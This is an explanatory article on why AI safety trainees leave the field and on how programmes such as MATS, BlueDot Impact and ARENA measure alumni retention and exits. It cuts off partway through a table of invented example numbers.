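# Leaving AI safety for other careers: exits, earning to give and later returns

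## What counts as leaving AI safety, and why do trainees leave?

AI safety is work to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and policy work in and around governments, along with the management, operations and grantmaking that both depend on. The field is small, and most newcomers enter it through specialised training programmes. Many who finish the training take jobs unrelated to AI safety, most visibly in software engineering and quantitative finance.

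A trainee is anyone who has completed an AI safety course, bootcamp or research fellowship. Trainees make an exit when they move into work whose purpose is not AI safety, even if they don't plan to stay. People who take jobs in government, security or AI companies to make AI safer have not made an exit.

### The usual route in

The standard path runs from an introductory course to a bootcamp, then to a fellowship (a paid, mentored training programme of a few weeks to several months, usually with a research project at the end) and finally to a job. People skip steps, and quite a few repeat them. Well-known programmes along the path include:

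- BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. It began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and had trained over 10,000 people by 2026.
- ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in technical safety and in governance. ML4Good (2026) aims them at people who have taken a first course and want a fellowship, a job or a project next.
- ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp in London for people who want to do safety research. ARENA (2026) had 26 people in the room for its eighth round, from 25 May to 26 June 2026.
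- LASR Labs, a fellowship in technical safety research.
- Talos Network, a fellowship for people going into AI governance.
- MATS, a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with a mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's programme was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and some fellows could stay on for six months or more.

The path narrows fast. BlueDot Impact counts its students in thousands, while a whole ARENA class would fit in one seminar room.

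### Why many trainees find no role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) gives the fullest description of the bottleneck. In late April 2026, Weronika Żurek gathered every post and document she could find from about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. By comparison, Bene, in an August 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That estimate is probably a few thousand too low, and it counts existing jobs, while the fellowship figure counts graduates per year. Some people also take several fellowships, so 2,500 places means fewer than 2,500 people. Even after those corrections, the field would have to grow very quickly to employ most of one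 year's fellows.

Fellowships are hard to get. Żurek found, in research she had not yet published, that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship in safety research and policy, gives a range of 1–5% for programmes like its own and about 3% for itself. The best-documented case is the summer 2026 round of MATS, described in *MATS fellow selection* (2026). About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those clearly below the bar and graded the rest against rubrics. About 600 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. About 5.5% of applicants therefore received offers, a higher rate than at many other programmes, although MATS is one of the most famous in the field.

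Each application takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on forms for particular mentors, and got no offer.

A rejection is also weak evidence about ability. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three earlier MATS cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on an automated coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. Mentors rate only admitted applicants, which lowers such correlations, so the process probably sorts the whole pool better than these figures suggest. Near the cut-off, though, it probably rejects people much like those it admits.

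Fellows who do get through find that employers mostly need other kinds of people. Żurek finds the field short of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, research managers, grantmakers (perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide), and generalists, meaning operations staff and the people who run training programmes and build institutions. Fellowships mainly produce junior researchers. Organisations have too few seniors to supervise them, so they hire only people who can work almost alone, as MATS also heard in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Few entrants aim for the unfilled posts. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that people who come to the field generally want to do research rather than manage it.

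Advertised vacancies also favour experienced candidates. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) found 69 open roles in the public hiring feeds of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had a senior title such as director or chief of staff. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that employers fill through personal networks, though newcomers are even less likely to get those.

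People disagree about whether the shortage of generalists gives trainees another way in. According to Żurek, many generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want people for senior operations posts who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but they tend to find juniors with the commitment or experienced people without it. Marais (2026) describes the same market from the applicant's side in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. She was a freelance web designer who had spent six months on volunteer projects, courses and events, and she had no paid safety contract even though advisers kept telling her that the field needed her skills. A commenter under her post objected that if demand were so strong, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get hired, and that people should at least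 say the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists. That fits Żurek's evidence that the vacancies are real but the typical trainee cannot fill them.

A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave a different explanation, denying that senior jobs were waiting for juniors to grow into and blaming a lack of money. Żurek's material suggests instead that funders have so few staff that they leave promising projects unfunded. However, she had been around AI safety for only four months when she published her review, and she warns that most of her material comes from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

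### Lasting exits, temporary exits and delays

A former fellow who now writes trading software may have given up on AI safety, may be saving money to come back, or may still be applying for fellowships. The job title is the same in each case, and people often group them together.

A lasting exit is a departure with no plan to return. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn looked back on four years of trying to become an independent researcher in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Möhn called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible, but had it for only nine months of that time.

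A temporary exit comes with a plan to return, usually a financial one. Commenters on *Stop applying and get to work* advise people without savings to take a paying job, save enough to live on for several years, and then work on AI safety without needing a grant. One suggested saving enough for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what you expect to use. This is advice rather than a record of what people did, and people who leave intending to return may not do so.

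Someone who is still training or applying has not left AI safety, and many people apply more than once. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round, or 26%, had applied to MATS before. At least one mentor's group ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants as candidates, against 6.2% of first-time applicants. Most of that gap arose in the early screening; among those who reached the final stage on the main research track, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. People who came close the first time are presumably the most likely to try again, so the gap doesn't show that waiting a year doubles anyone's chances.

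Other people spend the delay doing more fellowships. Christopher Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job, including Talos and MATS, and found that over 10% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship. One person in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), the class list of a research fellowship, had already completed both LASR and MATS. Bene calls this a gig economy and suspects that much of the 80% of pre-2025 alumni whom MATS (2026) counts as working in AI safety or security reflects movement between temporary posts. This is hard to check, as Bene found no census of the field that separates stable jobs from fellowships, short grants and job search.

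To an outsider, a delay in entering AI safety can look like an exit. Marais supported herself with commercial web design the whole time she was trying to get into the field.

### No role to take, or a different life to lead

Some people leave AI safety because nobody will hire them, and others leave because they want to do something else. A rough test is whether they would accept a suitable safety job if offered one. No source gives the number of people who leave for each reason, and the available evidence is limited to personal accounts and a few small surveys.

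*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a clear case of finding no role. Its author, a software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree, took a policy master's in order to work on AI, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, sent research summaries to a senior official and finished with a government internship. Then came applications to every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation with vacancies that had a link to the *International AI Safety Report*. None led to an interview. The author blames a thin job market in Canada and a lack of hands-on policy experience, but still struggles to square the result with all the officials and researchers who had said how qualified they sounded. A year after the internship ended, the author gave up. By then the search had also used up the will to continue, so even this case is not pure.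 (The author had not been through an AI safety programme and so was not strictly a trainee, though a trainee in the same city would have faced the same vacancies.)

Income is the most obvious reason people choose to leave. A commenter under Marais's post said that one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn. She said she had also seen other professionals spend months on the transition before taking opportunities in other sectors. Under *Stop applying and get to work*, another commenter pointed out that people with children or large student loans cannot live on short, unstable fellowships, and described people who had felt pressure to quit their jobs anyway. Some people never get as far as a fellowship. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for engineers and researchers who cannot pause their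 careers or leave their families for months of full-time training abroad.

The effect of location is harder to isolate. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel…* reports a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 of them in safety jobs and 20 hoping for one. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the lack of local, well-paying safety jobs highest of 15 barriers (3.11), followed by lack of mentorship (3.03), while financial limits scored 2.24. Governance people rated the job shortage (3.46) and financial limits (2.92) higher than the group as a whole did, while technical people rated lack of mentorship highest (3.30). The top item combines scarcity, location and pay, so their effects can't be separated, and all respondents were still in the field or trying to enter it. Żurek notes that governance work clusters in Washington and Brussels, and that public institutions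 may require citizenship or a security clearance, so some candidates may be ineligible even if they are willing to move.

Living from one short grant to the next is also a strain. Bene writes that many early positions are programmes of 9 to 12 weeks or three to five months, each followed by another application. Postdoctoral researchers have insecure jobs too, but theirs generally last years. Bene thinks this strain could drive people out of AI safety as it does out of academia, and proposes surveys to find out.

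Some people leave after they have found a place in the field, for reasons that more vacancies would not fix. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a participant in the Generator Residency, a summer programme for generalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, who arrived fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly and moved back toward a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. Their colleagues talked about AI over lunch, their housemates worked on it, and they spent evenings at events about it. The post also lists more ordinary reasons for leaving, such as a bad manager, a job that fits poorly, disliking the city, or a move that does not work for a partner.

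Nobody knows how common this is. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* summarises a survey of about 80 people in high-impact causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and went well beyond AI safety, and the 45% figure covers cutting back as well as leaving. Bene compares the survey with a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, in which 51% had considered leaving over their mental health at work. If the comparison is fair, ordinary career pressure, rather than thinking about catastrophe, could account for much of the strain.

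Doubts about fit blur the distinction between leaving for lack of a role and leaving by choice. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 83% of respondents had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing a safety career. A trainee who concludes from repeated rejections that they lack ability may well describe leaving as a choice. Some of these trainees are probably wrong about their ability, since MATS's application scores track later performance only loosely.

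## What share of trainees leave, according to the published figures?

No training programme publishes an exit rate. Programmes publish the share of their alumni who work in AI safety, which ranges from 37% for one introductory course to 90% for one fellowship. Subtracting that share from 100% usually does not give the share who left, because the remainder also includes people who never answered the survey, people who are still applying, doctoral students and, for introductory courses, people who never tried to enter the field.

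Both the results and the methods vary between programmes. Some survey their alumni, some look them up online, and ARENA asks people on the last day of training what they plan to do next. A few programmes give a percentage without explaining how they got it.

### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

The best-documented survey is one that MATS ran in early to mid-2024 of alumni from its first four programmes, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 responses, from 46% of those surveyed. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (research on how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 78% at the top of the MATS report is the sum of these two figures.

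The 78% figure is generous because it counts interns together with permanent staff, and includes independent researchers who may have had a grant, savings or no income at all. MATS published some descriptions of current work that it considered representative. One person had just finished an introductory fellowship and was doing a project at AI Safety Camp, another training programme. Another was a postdoc on topics outside alignment who thought about alignment in their spare time. A third respondent, asked about career plans, had been applying for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. MATS does not say which category any of them chose, and the right category is debatable for all three.

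One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful. MATS had first published 7%, or five people. Its correction removed two people who had not finished the programme before the survey's cut-off date, and two who had finished in time but answered only in September 2024, after MATS had drawn its data. Including those two late answers gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because it leaves out other people who also answered late. The categories also overlap, since some people on safety teams at large AI companies ticked both alignment and capabilities. The figure depends too heavily on who is counted to support any claim about how many alumni go into capabilities work.

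The remaining fifth or so of respondents, about 15 people, were doing something else. This group would include anyone who had left for an ordinary software or finance job, but also anyone studying another subject or looking for work.

The people who didn't answer matter much more than those 15. If 72 people are 46% of the total, MATS had about 157 alumni from these programmes, and about 85 of them did not reply. About 56 of the respondents were in the field (78% of 72). Let *q* be the share of the 85 silent alumni who were in the field as well. The share for all 157 is then:

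(56 + 85*q*) / 157

The survey contains no information about *q*, so the true share could be anything between the results for *q* = 0 and *q* = 1.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Share of all alumni in the field |
|---|---|
| All of them had left (*q* = 0) | 36% |
| They were half as likely as respondents to be in the field (*q* = 0.39) | 57% |
| They were just like the respondents (*q* = 0.78) | 78% |
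| None of them had left (*q* = 1) | 90% |

Between 10% and 64% of these alumni were outside the field in 2024. If only the 35 or so people who were working or interning in alignment count as in the field, and independent researchers do not, the range rises to between 22% and 76%.

Neither extreme is believable, because many researchers still in the field ignore surveys and some people who have left answer them. But people who have changed careers have less reason to answer a questionnaire from an old fellowship, so 78% is probably too high because of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. We can only guess by how much. The 57% row shows how far a fairly ordinary amount of bias would move the result.

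MATS knew that the data were incomplete, and wrote in a reply under the report that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since that information is usually public. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, later wrote that an updated impact analysis was under way, in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 programmes. In the same comments, ML4Good announced that it had just published its own impact assessment, which includes a response rate and, unlike the 2024 MATS report, an attempt to extrapolate to the alumni who did not respond.

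### Later figures from MATS

MATS also surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension between April and July 2024 to finish their research. This follow-up took place about five months after the extension ended. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, their own funding and a good research plan to get into the extension, so they were a selected group within an already selective programme.

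Of those 18 alumni, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, 4 (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and 3 (17%) had no job. MATS counted any paid position in a company, a university or another programme as a job. It described the three unemployed alumni as a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme.

Subtracting the 61% from 100% gives a misleading exit rate for this group, because the other 39% were four people doing PhDs and three without a job, who may still have been applying. The only clear exit is one person (6%) who was building skills in industry outside AI safety. MATS mentions someone, possibly the same person, who took a technical job that did not involve safety at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models). The 18 therefore include one or two visible exits, or 6–11%. The categories also overlap. The 61%, 22% and 17% already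 add up to 100%, so MATS must have counted the person in industry as doing at least some safety work.

With 18 respondents, each answer changes the result by almost six percentage points. The other 18 people in the group did not take part, so the share of the whole group working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31% (if none of them do) to 81% (if all of them do).

The most recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents and is harder to use. The results come from an unsigned website, generated on 10 May 2026 from MATS's own application records to plan its autumn 2026 selection round. Someone at MATS or working for it presumably built the site, but it reads like a working document. The summary text gives the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation as 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort, while the table above it gives 83% to 100%.

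Both can't be right, and the table is more doubtful. It covers 106 of the respondents, and its column for frontier labs runs from 50% to 100% across cohorts. Weighted by cohort size, the table's figures would put about 95% of respondents at safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, so most would have to be at both. One row lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at a frontier lab. In its own follow-up of that group, MATS had found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. All four may have joined one by 2025, but a coding error seems more likely.

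Even if the table were correct, it would be weak evidence of how many people leave. Participation was voluntary, and *MATS fellow selection*, the overview page of the same site, warns that the survey attracts engaged and successful alumni and should serve only as an upper bound. If the survey went to nearly all of the roughly 446 people MATS had trained by then, about 28% answered. Of the 106 people in the table, 33 came from the eighth programme and its extension. The seventh ran in the winter of 2024–25, so the eighth presumably ran in summer 2025, and its fellows would have answered during training or just after it, before they had time to leave the field.

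In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS writes that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows so far, work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Kidd made a stronger claim in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*), where he said that 80% of the 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He then added that some of them were independent researchers on grants, which most people would not call a permanent job.

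The 446 is probably also the wrong denominator. In the same interview, Kidd said that about 75% of fellows go on to extensions of six months or a year. Many people who started in summer 2025 would therefore still have been in the programme in January 2026 and would not yet have had a chance to find permanent work. Elsewhere, MATS applies the 80% to alumni from before 2025, which is more plausible.

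Kidd also said he thought 98% of fellows were employed in some capacity. If this and the 80% cover the same people, 18% of MATS fellows, around 80 people, have paid work that is not a lasting position in AI safety. No other published number comes as close to an exit count for a whole programme, but the 18% is a rough estimate because it is based on a remark in an interview and would include people in extensions and other temporary safety posts.

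### Looking people up instead of asking them

A programme can look up alumni who don't respond to surveys, as BlueDot Impact did for the 342 people admitted to its 2022 alignment course. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares the CV or LinkedIn profile from each person's application with what they were doing two years later, based on LinkedIn, personal websites, blog posts and a January 2024 alumni survey. At the start, 18 people (5%) worked on AI safety. By 2024, 123 did, all roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%.

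This is the most reliable figure in this section because it is the only one that covers everyone a programme admitted. However, BlueDot had to judge whether there were signs that a person's work was motivated by AI safety, and it could easily miss people who post little online. It also did not reliably record attendance in 2022, so some of the 342 may have dropped out in the second week.

The 37% is also a poor guide to exits. Of the 342 people admitted, 324 were not working on AI safety when the course began. Most of the 219 who were not working on it in 2024 had probably carried on with the degree or job they already had, so they had never entered the field and could not have left it. Measuring exits would require knowing how many of the original 18 were still working on AI safety, which BlueDot does not report. It subtracts those 18 from the 123 who were working on AI safety in 2024 and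 reports 105 additional people, but that equals the number of newcomers only if all 18 stayed.

Arb Research, an outside evaluator, used a similar approach to evaluate AI Safety Camp. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), it traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps because it did not trust survey answers to be representative. It wanted to know how many new researchers the camp had produced, so it concentrated on people who did more safety research afterwards.

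The largest collection of careers is the 647 LinkedIn profiles that Clay reviewed for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay did this over a summer, probably in 2025, judging by the number of MATS alumni. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

Clay acknowledges that this estimate is rough. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay then judged person by person whether the work was AI safety, without a formal definition. When a reader asked about the criteria, Clay described the process as "eyeballing it a bit". The profiles also include some people who were still in a fellowship, and counting them as working in the field would raise the share.

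A more serious problem is that Clay could find only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, estimated at roughly a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, 218 profiles out of 446 fellows is 49%, which is consistent with that estimate. Someone who now works at a trading firm has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship than someone at a safety organisation, though people might list a well-known programme like MATS anyway. The true share of alumni in AI safety could be from 40% to 90% if the profiles cover half of them, or from 27% to 93% if they cover only a third.

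Clay later added, in reply to a comment, that about 4.5% of the fellows (around 30 people) worked at frontier labs without being explicitly on a safety team. Some will have left AI safety for ordinary engineering, while others may have taken the job to make the company's models safer.

Clay's LinkedIn search and the MATS survey give almost the same answer, which is somewhat reassuring because they could have been wrong in different ways. But both over-represent people who are visible in the field and still feel attached to it, so I would not treat the agreement as proof that only 20% of fellows end up elsewhere.

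It seems fair to guess that between a fifth and two-fifths of former fellows from selective fellowships are outside AI safety at any one time, including some who are studying or looking for work.

Clay's most reliable results are about repeat fellowships, because identifying them doesn't require deciding what counts as AI safety. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship Clay was looking at and 72 had done one after it, including 13 who had done both. The rates differ a good deal between programmes.

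| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart (technical research) | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS (researchers from other sciences) | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
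| IAPS (AI policy) | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All, each person counted once | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows often seem to go on to other programmes, while MATS is more often the last fellowship people do. The true rates of repeat fellowships are probably higher, since people tend to leave their less prestigious fellowships off LinkedIn. Clay considers this much repetition inefficient. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is really paid time to change careers, with a mentor, some people will need three months and others six. Retention rates do not distinguish between a second fellowship and a job.

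### Plans on the last day of training

ARENA surveys its participants on the final day, while everybody is in the room. This solves the problem of low response rates, but the answers only show what participants hope to do next.

The fourth round of ARENA ran in September and October 2024 with 33 participants. On the last day, four had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, and 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10 over the programme, though two people became less confident. ARENA's staff, replying to a comment, described those two as a low attrition rate, but a drop from 9 to 8 would have counted, so neither had necessarily decided against a safety career, let alone left one.

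The ARENA report on the seventh round, held in January and February 2026, lists no finalized job offers. Four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes for technical safety roles. According to the body of the report, 14 of the other 25 were applying and 11 were planning to apply. But according to the summary, 24 were applying or planning to, and one worked on alignment part-time and did not want to go full-time. Confidence rose again, from 8.3 to 8.7.

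Almost nobody finishes an ARENA course intending to leave AI safety. This is unsurprising because ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, and it asks about their plans at the end of a five-week course that they rated 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. Many participants also have a career to go back to. Several people in the 2024 round needed leave from work to attend, and the 2026 round included seven software engineers. Someone who applies for safety jobs for six months without success and stays in their old job would still be counted as planning a safety career, so ARENA would need to ask again a year later to find out how many people left.

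### Placement rates without a method

Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, an appeal for donations, reports that 58 of Talos's 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety, but it does not explain how they were counted. The wording covers anyone who ever made such a move, including people who have since left. Talos also arranges six-month paid placements for its best fellows and does not say whether a placement counts as a role. The appeal also mentions an alumni network of over 100 professionals. The network may include people who were never fellows, but if the share should be calculated out of 100 alumni, it would be 58%.

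The evidence is even thinner for LASR Labs, which claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found this claim only in recruitment posts. A rate that high is possible, since LASR takes about 12 to 16 people at a time, but outsiders can't check it without the number of alumni, a date and a definition. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted. That figure can't be compared with the 37% BlueDot reported for its 2022 course, which had a different time limit and counted only safety work.

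The table puts the main figures next to each other.

| Source | Date | Who is behind the figure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Survey | 78% in alignment work; 49% without independent researchers |
| MATS extension | December 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | Survey and interviews | 61% full-time in safety |
| MATS | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni, response rate unpublished | Opt-in survey | 50–80% or more in the text, 83–100% in the table |
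| BlueDot Impact | January 2024 | All 342 people admitted in 2022 | Online search and survey | 37% full-time in safety |
| Clay | Probably 2025 | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Online search | About 80% in safety |
| ARENA, fourth round | October 2024 | 33 participants | Last-day survey | 4 with safety jobs, 24 applying or planning to |
| ARENA, seventh round | February 2026 | 29 participants | Last-day survey | 4 in hiring processes, 24 or 25 applying or planning to |
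| Talos Network | 2022–2025 | 83 alumni | Unpublished | 70% moved into AI policy or safety |
| LASR Labs | Undated | Unpublished | Unpublished | 90% went on to AI safety or security |

### Why 37% and 78% can both be right

BlueDot's 37% and MATS's 78% come from very different groups of people. BlueDot offered places to about three in four applicants (342 of 450) on a part-time introductory course that people could take out of curiosity. MATS now makes offers to about one applicant in 20, and its fellows set aside months to do research. People willing to do that have mostly chosen the field already, so the two figures would differ even if neither programme affected anyone's career.

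The denominators differ too. BlueDot divided by everyone it had admitted and counted anyone it could not trace as not working in AI safety, while MATS divided only by the people who replied. If MATS had counted every alumnus who did not reply as out of the field, its result would have been 56 out of 157, or 36%, the same as BlueDot's. The choice of denominator alone can therefore account for a gap of 40 points. The match is a coincidence and does not show that the programmes do equally well, because BlueDot had searched for its missing people, whereas most of MATS's had simply not replied.

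The definitions also raise MATS's figure relative to BlueDot's. BlueDot counted people who worked on AI safety roughly full-time. MATS also counted interns and independent researchers, and excluding the independent researchers lowers its figure from 78% to 49%.

### What nobody has counted

No programme or researcher has published the share of trainees who earn to give, or who go into software engineering, quantitative finance or any other particular occupation outside AI safety. The closest figure comes from a survey that MATS gave to 16 people near the end of the spring 2024 extension. At most 30% of them mentioned alternative paths, a category that included earning to give, among their uncertainties. They were still in the programme and were describing worries about the future.

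The timing of these figures is almost as unclear. A retention rate needs a stated interval, such as one year after training, but most of these figures mix people who finished last month with people who finished three years ago. The exceptions are BlueDot's two-year interval and the five-month interval in the MATS extension. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions the LinkedIn data could answer, and has offered to share the data with people who want to work on them.

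## How should exits and returns be counted?

Anyone calculating retention rates from Clay's profiles would need to define leaving and know when each move happened. The dates matter because in a 2026 survey of current jobs, someone who left in 2024 and returned in 2025 looks the same as someone who never left. Few programmes have publicly addressed either problem.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety, audited how 17 talent programmes measure their own results. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, LASR Labs, Talos and AI Safety Camp. An AI tool did the first search, and Thomas-Walters checked every figure against the live page.

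None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, and none had set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats next to their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. These counts cover only what programmes publish, and some may keep much better records in private.

The same gaps make exits hard to count, though Thomas-Walters was not looking for exit rates. Without a response rate, nobody can put limits on how many of the alumni who did not respond have left. A programme that chooses its outcome measure after seeing the data can pick "works in AI safety", "works in AI safety or security" or "found an impactful role", and each implies a different number of leavers.

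A comparison group can also show whether training keeps people in the field who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered safety research anyway, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect whom MATS admits. The placement figures for BlueDot Impact's 2022 course have the same problem. Of the 105 additional people BlueDot found working on AI safety two years later, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to.

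Programmes usually estimate their effect by asking participants what difference the training made, which gives very unstable estimates. When Arb Research surveyed alumni of AI Safety Camp, 4 of the 24 who replied (16.7%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

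### Replies from MATS and ML4Good

Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, replied to the audit that MATS mainly exists to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't try to pick people who would never have got there without it. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes the evaluation easier, since the time from application to first safety job is simple to observe and MATS could compare it for fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected.

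A commenter from global health wanted MATS to go further and fill one round by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd objected that AI is advancing too quickly to use a cohort for an experiment, and that the results worth measuring take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also said that mentors, who volunteer their time, choose the fellows and would refuse people they had not picked. The point about mentors is a strong objection to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, it doesn't apply to the audit's own proposal, which only involves looking back at past applicants and wouldn't require mentors to take anyone.

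Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. One commenter replied that a funder wants to know which available grant is best, which is a different question from how a programme changed its participants' careers. Another said that published assessments would help applicants and other donors, and would let outsiders improve the methods. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than a funder or the programme itself, but doubted that anyone could hire one. He argued that such a team would need to understand AI safety strategy, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term. That worry is reasonable for measuring impact but matters much less for counting exits, because checking whether a former fellow works at a trading firm doesn't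 require judging which research will prove useful.

ML4Good responded differently to the audit's criticism, by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment states the response rate, the estimate for people who did not answer, and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before the alumni survey, though not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group but said it would aim for one with its next cohort. ML4Good was not among the 17 programmes audited, so its assessment does not change the audit's totals.

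### Which moves count as exits?

Alumni do not classify themselves consistently. One of the few alumni who told MATS they worked on AI capabilities described the work as "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. An outsider reading that description would probably have classified the person as working in AI safety.

Programmes' rules vary too. Kairos (2026), which runs the research programme SPAR and supports university groups, identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent looked people up, then staff checked each one by hand and kept only those at organisations they considered mission-aligned. Someone doing safety research for any other employer would not count. Kairos does not say how many people it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a share. In the 2025 alumni survey from MATS, a blank answer counts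 as a "no", so someone who skipped a question about their employer would appear to be outside the field.

A workable rule is to classify people by the purpose of their main work and record everything else separately. This rule does not settle several common cases.

An independent researcher without funding still counts as working in AI safety as long as safety research takes up most of their working time. Because savings run out, these researchers should be reported separately and checked again every few months. Those who take an unrelated full-time job count as exits, even if they continue their research in the evenings.

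An engineer who leaves safety work for a bank and donates a third of their salary to safety organisations also counts as an exit, however useful the money is. Some readers will see this as another way of staying in the field, so a programme should publish the number of donors so that those readers can add them back. It also has to set a minimum donation, or someone who once gave $50 could count as a donor. A programme can't identify donors from LinkedIn, because people don't list their donations there.

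The thesis topic is the best guide to whether a doctoral student has left AI safety. One MATS alumnus who had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project, which counts as safety work. A student who goes from a fellowship into a PhD on protein folding counts as an exit, even if they hope to use the skills in AI safety later. This rule also counts a student who takes a summer off from that PhD to do a fellowship and goes back as planned, although that student never changed careers. A programme that records what people did before training can report these students separately.

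Volunteers are easier to classify. Someone who runs a local AI safety group on Saturdays and sells insurance during the week works in insurance.

People between jobs have not left the field, but they are not working in it either. Any count of them should include how long they have been searching, because a fellow who finished three weeks ago is in a very different situation from one who has been applying for two years.

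These choices can change the result a great deal. The invented numbers below show the statuses of 100 alumni 18 months after training. The lenient rule counts job-seekers and anyone with a remaining link to AI safety or to research as staying. The strict rule counts only paid safety work as staying.

| Status at 18 months | People | Exit under lenient rule? | Exit under main-work rule? | Exit under strict rule? |
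|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid safety work | 55 | No | No | No |
| Unrelated job, no other link | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who donates | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| PhD on another topic | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer with an unrelated job | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
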